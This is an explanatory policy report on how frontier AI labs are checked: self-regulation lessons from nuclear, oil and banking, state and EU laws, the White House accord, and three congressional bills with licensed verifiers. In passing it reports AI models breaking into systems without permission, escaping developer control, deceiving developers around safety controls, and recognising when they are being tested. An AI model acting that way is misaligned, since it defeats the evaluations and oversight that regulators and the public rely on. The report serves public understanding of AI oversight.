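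In 2022 the European Union adopted the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of a large platform's worldwide turnover. Twitter, now called X, left a separate voluntary code on disinformation in 2023. The Act was mandatory, so X was still bound by it, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined the company €120 million for breaking it.

A social media platform can delete a hateful post at little expense, but it could lose a lot of money by changing a feed that keeps teenagers watching. The companies did not fix their feeds themselves, and courts and legislators eventually intervened. Australia banned children under 16 from holding accounts in December 2025, and Meta agreed to its settlement over addictive design in August 2026.

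### Which of the conditions for success do AI companies meet?

Self-regulation seems to work best when somebody can see how each company is performing, one company's failure hurts the others, the group can seriously hurt a member by expelling it, and a regulator can step in if the group fails. INPO met all four conditions. The chemical industry of the 1990s had a regulator and a shared bad reputation, but no penalty that members feared.

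| | Visible performance | Shared reputation | Costly expulsion | Regulator in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power under INPO | Yes, to peers | Yes | Yes, through insurance | Yes |
| US chemicals in the 1990s | Pollution only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Social media in Europe before 2022 | Some removed posts | Partly | No | Weak |
| Frontier AI in December 2026 | Partly | Partly | No | No licensing agency |

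Examples from a few industries aren't enough to prove that every condition is necessary, and the study of chemical accidents suggests that a scheme meeting only some of them could still do some good. But frontier AI in late 2026 looks more like the chemical industry than the nuclear one, and it doesn't have a regulator as the chemical industry does.

Outsiders could see more of the labs' performance than they could a year earlier. Anthropic had agreed to give evaluators permanent access, and companies such as Gray Swan tested models after release. But models may recognise those tests. INPO also inspects a reactor every two years, and a lab can release several new models in that time.

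A company can also measure the wrong thing. The oil company BP said injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. In 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers, and investigators found that managers had watched the injury rate while the risk of a catastrophe grew. Five years later the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 people. An AI lab could similarly reduce the small faults its customers notice while learning little about whether it might lose control of a model.

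AI labs share a reputation to some extent. The oil spill commission, quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, wrote that an industry's reputation ultimately depends on its "lowest-performing members". Anthropic told investors much the same about AI. But a frightened ChatGPT customer can switch to Claude, so one lab's accident may also bring its rivals business, whereas after Three Mile Island no power company could hope to gain from another's meltdown.

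Nobody can expel a lab from anything it needs, and leaving SAFA, the labs' planned standards body, would presumably do a member little harm. Insurers made INPO's grades matter financially, but several insurers have been trying to avoid covering AI risks altogether. If rivals used SAFA to cut a lab off from customers or suppliers, the lab might sue them under antitrust law.

Publishing grades is easier than enforcing them. Benioff proposed a list ranking companies by ethical standards, according to Herrera, and the Future of Life Institute already grades AI labs on safety. But xAI could carry on as before after getting an F in July, whereas a reactor that gets INPO's lowest grade has to shut down.

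Washington also had no regulator that could take over if the labs failed. The News International reported in September that the Trump administration had little interest in regulating AI. Experience with banks shows why this matters. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission started a voluntary programme that left large investment banks to assess their own risks. After Bear Stearns and others misjudged the housing market, the commission's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008.

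The oil spill commission concluded that an industry won't reduce its risks enough without effective government oversight, but that government can't do the job alone. Before Three Mile Island, nuclear operators had many federal rules to follow, and some wrongly believed that complying with them made a plant safe. INPO improved on this by evaluating how well people ran the plants. A good private body for AI could do the same, since its staff would probably understand the models better than most officials.

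Such a body would still need time to gain authority. INPO was about nine years old when Peach Bottom's owner lost its top executives, which convinced the industry of INPO's power. If SAFA starts in early 2027 and develops at the same speed, it will reach that point in 2036.

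## What outside checks do AI companies face?

In December 2026, no American statute required a frontier lab to get permission before training or releasing a model. California law did require labs to publish safety rules and report some incidents, and the European Union could fine them for breaking its AI Act. The White House relied mostly on voluntary promises, while members of Congress drafted bills that would go further.

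### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 is the first American law written for frontier models. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and stricter duties for the most powerful ones.

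All three laws use the amount of computation used in training to decide which models are powerful enough to need special rules. The threshold in California and New York is 10²⁶ operations, or 1 followed by 26 zeros. Europe's threshold for the stricter duties is a tenth of that.

| | Who is covered | What they must publish or report | Largest fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers above the threshold, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million a year | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and critical incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in danger) | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
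| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, defined much as in California | A safety framework, and incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | All makers of general-purpose models sold in the EU | Technical documentation and a summary of training data; for the most powerful models, also safety tests and reports of serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026, models already on sale by August 2027 |

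New York's legislature first passed a much tougher version of the state's law, which would have banned a lab from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban, cut the fines and brought most of the law into line with California's. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed some delays to the AI Act, mainly to the rules for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring. It did not propose changing the dates for the duties on general-purpose models.

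The state laws depend on safety frameworks that the labs write themselves. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies an emerging consensus around this approach. The approach gives some legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, since California can fine a large lab under SB 53 for breaking its own published framework. But a lab can avoid violations by promising less. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, and it didn't stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

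SB 53 also has a gap that may have left OpenAI with no duty to report the Hugging Face break-in to California. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if somebody dies or is injured, and the break-in injured nobody. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls can count too, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The gap may help explain why the state's lawsuit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older grounds for suing.

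California can fine a company at most $1 million for one violation, which a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about every ten minutes. Europe could fine the same company $1.5 billion. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market, which neither state can do under its law. But the Commission gained its power to enforce these duties only in August 2026, a few weeks after the break-in. A withdrawal order also would not stop a lab in San Francisco from training the next model.

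### What the White House asks for

The News International reports that Trump called fears about AI safety a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president. Much like Altman's argument, this asks for the public's trust, but in the president instead of the companies. It also sets no standard for labs to meet, and the guardrail could disappear at the next election.

Trump's officials have done more than his remarks suggest. They had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security, but Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a "remarkable shift" after April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Around the start of June, Trump signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity, although the White House remained sceptical of strict requirements for companies (Axios, *What's inside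 the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026).

On 29 September, two weeks after Dreamforce, Trump signed a safety accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic (Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). It contained four commitments but no dates. The companies agreed on dates on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to:

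- form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models
- hire an external auditor
- announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls

By the end of January 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review whether the company is complying.

The accord covers Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had opposed a joint slowdown, and Musk's company, whose models have done badly in outside safety assessments. Neither Altman's appeal nor the planned standards body had persuaded all three to take part. But the accord is nonbinding, as a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, and a company that misses a date faces no penalty. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could hire one on 31 December,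 meet its commitment and still have no audit results a year later.

The administration may have gone further on security incidents. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) reports that on 9 October the administration made it mandatory for AI companies to report and fix such incidents, after an Anthropic model had entered government networks without permission. AiSeek is a weak source for such a large change. If the report is right, labs have a federal duty to disclose their worst failures, but the penalties for not doing so are unclear.

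The administration also seems to have some say over releases already. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring government approval of advanced models would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. An informal arrangement can start quickly and change as officials learn more. But the public can't see what standard officials apply, and companies have no clear way to appeal. Officials could also approve a favoured company's model, or delay a critic's, for reasons unrelated to safety.

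The administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI themselves. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless a judge blocks it or Congress overrides it.

### The three bills in Congress

Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI safety by the time Altman spoke at Dreamforce, though its members had written many AI bills. Eleven bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, John Kennedy was about to propose an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a safety bill, but senators expected none of these to move soon (Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill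 switch bill on Wednesday*). Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing leaders of both parties for a vote on their safety bill (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

By early December there were three more detailed proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

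| | FRONTIER Act, as revised in November | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
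| How the government can block a release | By stopping a model it finds dangerous | By refusing the approval that every advanced model needs | By order of the Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The most important difference between the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act is what happens when nobody is sure whether a model is safe. The MONITOR Act makes a company wait for approval, so doubt delays the release, while the FRONTIER Act lets the company go ahead unless the government finds a reason to stop it. Tests of frontier models often give unclear results, partly because models can recognise when they are being tested, so this difference could determine the outcome in many cases. The MONITOR Act is closer to Altman's own rule that OpenAI should not go ahead without a credible safety case.

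The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three. Evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before release, which matters because the Hugging Face break-in involved an unreleased prototype. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, could also limit how quickly a company's models gain new abilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

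These limits would achieve by law what Amodei wanted the labs to agree among themselves, without the antitrust risk of a private agreement. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to take effect, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, most of the labs' new duties would begin in July 2028. OpenAI released two successive flagship models between July and November 2026, or about one every two months. At that rate, it would release about nine more in the 18 months before the main rules applied.

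#### How the FRONTIER Act changed

The FRONTIER Act's treatment of state law has changed, so statements about it need a date. The Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published in June. That draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought the override would make it do more harm than good.

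Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act itself on 23 July, with Trahan and four other members from both parties. This version barred states from imposing new duties on labs to disclose catastrophic risks, submit to outside audits or report incidents. The July 2026 *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, as examples of laws the clause targeted. The bill left states free to enforce general laws and rules on how people use AI. Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, defended it in a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork".

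Trahan published a summary of a new version of the bill on 19 November (Targeted News Service). By 4 December, Hashim and colleagues had reported that the bill no longer overrode stronger state laws. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan said they were still talking. He may have required the override in return for his support. A single national rule is easier for companies to follow, and Republicans have generally wanted one, but a weak federal law that replaces stronger state laws could leave the public worse off than no federal law.

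Any bill that has not become law by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that the Democrats control, and Trump could still veto it.

### How licensed verification would work

Two of the three bills rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government would license to check the labs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text from July, sets out the process in detail:

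1. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security writes the licensing rules.
2. An organisation applies for a licence. It submits a plan for testing the labs' precautions, correcting any faults and keeping its methods up to date, and it has to show that it is independent of the AI industry.
3. Every very large developer hires a licensed verifier. A developer is very large if, over the previous three years, it earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI.
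4. The verifier examines the company's safety framework, management, monitoring and precautions. It can see unredacted records at any time.
5. If the precautions are inadequate, the verifier recommends corrections.
6. If the verifier finds an imminent risk of catastrophe, it tells the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90 days, after which the Secretary would need fresh findings to renew it. A company that defied an order could have to pay $10 million a day, and wilful defiance would be a crime. A company subject to an order could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify it.

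The obvious weakness is that the lab chooses its own verifier. Only a few companies would need one, so a verifier that lost a client could lose much of its income. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the mortgage securities the banks were selling.

The July bill is meant to deal with this by revoking a verifier's licence if a model it passed turns out to lack adequate precautions, unless the verifier had spotted the fault and recommended a proper correction that the lab ignored. This gives verifiers a reason to find problems. But the threat is a weak deterrent to carelessness about rare disasters. If a careless verdict had a 1% chance of coming to light each year, a verifier could expect to keep its licence for about a century.

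Government evaluators would avoid this conflict of interest. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that with only about five frontier labs, a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than relying on a new private industry. But officials would answer to an administration that has its own reasons to approve or delay a model.

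The standard that verifiers apply matters as much as their independence. In the July text, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $300 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. On a literal reading, it would pass even if six more months of testing could remove nearly all the danger, because the standard compares releasing the model with never having it. A better standard would compare releasing it now with releasing it later.

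Most people would also want to know who gets the $300 billion and who bears the risk, and the definition doesn't distinguish between them.

The July text would require companies to report more kinds of incidents than California's SB 53 does. Any loss of control over a frontier model would count, whether or not it injured anybody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. However, *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the bill lacked whistleblower protections. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, and they may know things that a verifier would not think to ask about.

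### The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised

The embedded evaluators that the two companies promised in September resemble licensed verifiers, but a lab can withdraw a promise.

| | Embedded evaluators | Licensed verifiers, July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Why the lab lets them in | It has promised to | The law requires it |
| Who approves them | The lab | The Commerce Department |
| Who hears what they find | The public, at Anthropic, if the evaluators choose to publish | The Commerce Department |
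| What happens if they find serious danger | They can warn the company and the public | The Commerce Secretary can suspend the model |

Voluntary verification has one advantage, at least at Anthropic: the public can see the results, whereas a licensed verifier's assessment would go only to officials. The July bill would separately require large labs to have an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, and to publish it with sensitive passages removed. But a company with weak rules could pass that audit as long as it followed them.

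Embedded evaluators could also start much sooner, since they need no law, licences or new government office. But as of early December, neither company seems to have announced that its evaluators had begun work. It is also unclear who will pay them. METR, which Amodei named as an example, has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. If the companies use evaluators on those terms, they will have less financial influence over them than they would over a licensed verifier.

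OpenAI's promise is vaguer than Anthropic's, because Altman did not say what the evaluators could publish. Evaluators who can't publish anything reassure only the company, even if they have full access.

### What OpenAI supports and opposes

On 15 September, the day Altman asked the world to trust AI companies, Chris Lehane told a roundtable of lawmakers in Washington that OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent verification. According to TMTPost, this was the first time OpenAI had publicly backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. Altman could have made his case at Dreamforce more convincing by mentioning this support, which showed that OpenAI was not asking people to rely on trust alone.

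But it did not endorse the rest of the bill, including the Commerce Secretary's power to suspend a model. Without that power, a company could release a model even after a verifier had told the government it was dangerous. Lehane was also talking about the July version, which would have overridden state laws, so his support may not extend to the November revision.

OpenAI had set out broader ideas by June in a blueprint for federal rules. The plan included audits by private assessors, a requirement that models pass an assessment before the government buys them, and a national standard in place of state laws. OpenAI also accepted liability for severe harm, with "no blanket safe harbor", or general protection from lawsuits. This is a welcome change from the liability shield it backed in Illinois in the spring. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the blueprint states liability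 as a single principle that somebody still has to turn into a workable standard.

A requirement tied to government purchases also leaves a large gap. A model could fail the assessment and still be released to everyone else, and a lab would not have to submit a research prototype it never intended to sell.

OpenAI's leaders also have political influence of their own. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political group that wants national AI rules in place of state ones. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York legislature and was running for Congress. Brockman gave the money personally, so it isn't proof of OpenAI's policy. Still, a legislator considering a strict bill will notice that the group targeted Bores, whether the money came from Brockman or from OpenAI. On the other side, Anthropic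 has donated $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

OpenAI's record suggests that it wants one set of federal rules and accepts outside inspection, but would rather keep the final decision for itself. The MONITOR Act would come close to creating the licensing agency that Altman proposed in 2023, so his response to the bill would be the best available evidence of whether he still wants one.

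### The case against more regulation

Defenders of self-regulation can concede that companies are sometimes careless and still argue that legislators and officials would do worse. Congress took no action on Altman's proposal for more than three years, and in that time AI went from writing essays to breaking into computer systems. A law that described the dangerous models of 2023 would have been badly out of date by 2026.

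Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, argues that AI is hard to measure and "moves faster than any law can keep up with", according to Capitol Releases. He concludes that Congress should let accountable private verifiers compete instead of trying to write perfect rules. This is an argument against detailed statutes more than against regulation. A law can give an agency a goal and let it update the technical requirements, as aviation regulators do.

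The July FRONTIER Act shows how easily legislators can get this wrong, because it let the Under Secretary raise the computation threshold above which the rules cover a model, but not lower it. If the computation needed to train a model with the same abilities halves each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take a quarter of that in two years, and a lab could build an equally dangerous one without being covered.

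Government expertise is the harder problem, because few people understand frontier models well and the labs can pay them far more than an agency can. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, criticises the July bill for doing little to set up the office that would run the system. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that requiring CAISI to assess models would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new releases. An understaffed regulator could delay safe models for months or approve dangerous ones after a quick look.

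This is a better reason to hire more experts before giving an agency the power to approve every model than to leave the decision to the companies. Congress could pay AI inspectors industry salaries, as INPO does for nuclear inspectors, and bill the labs.

Benioff made a simpler argument at Dreamforce when ABC7 San Francisco asked him about new laws. "I think that we already have regulations around the models," he said. California and Europe do have some, but those regulations mostly require companies to assess and disclose risks. At the time, no federal law defined what counted as a safe model, and the White House accord was still two weeks away.

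Opponents of regulation can also point to competition from Chinese labs, which Amodei himself saw as a limit on how far American labs could slow down. China does require companies to register many generative AI services and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public, though the rules are largely about controlling what the models output.

The argument is stronger against some rules than others. Reporting an incident within 72 hours or letting a verifier read internal records would hardly slow a lab down. The SAFE AI Act's limits on how fast models improve could cause American companies to lose their lead if CAISI set them without regard to what Chinese labs were doing. The draft would let CAISI tighten the limits when the lead was large and relax them when it shrank, but CAISI would need staff who could judge the size of the lead.
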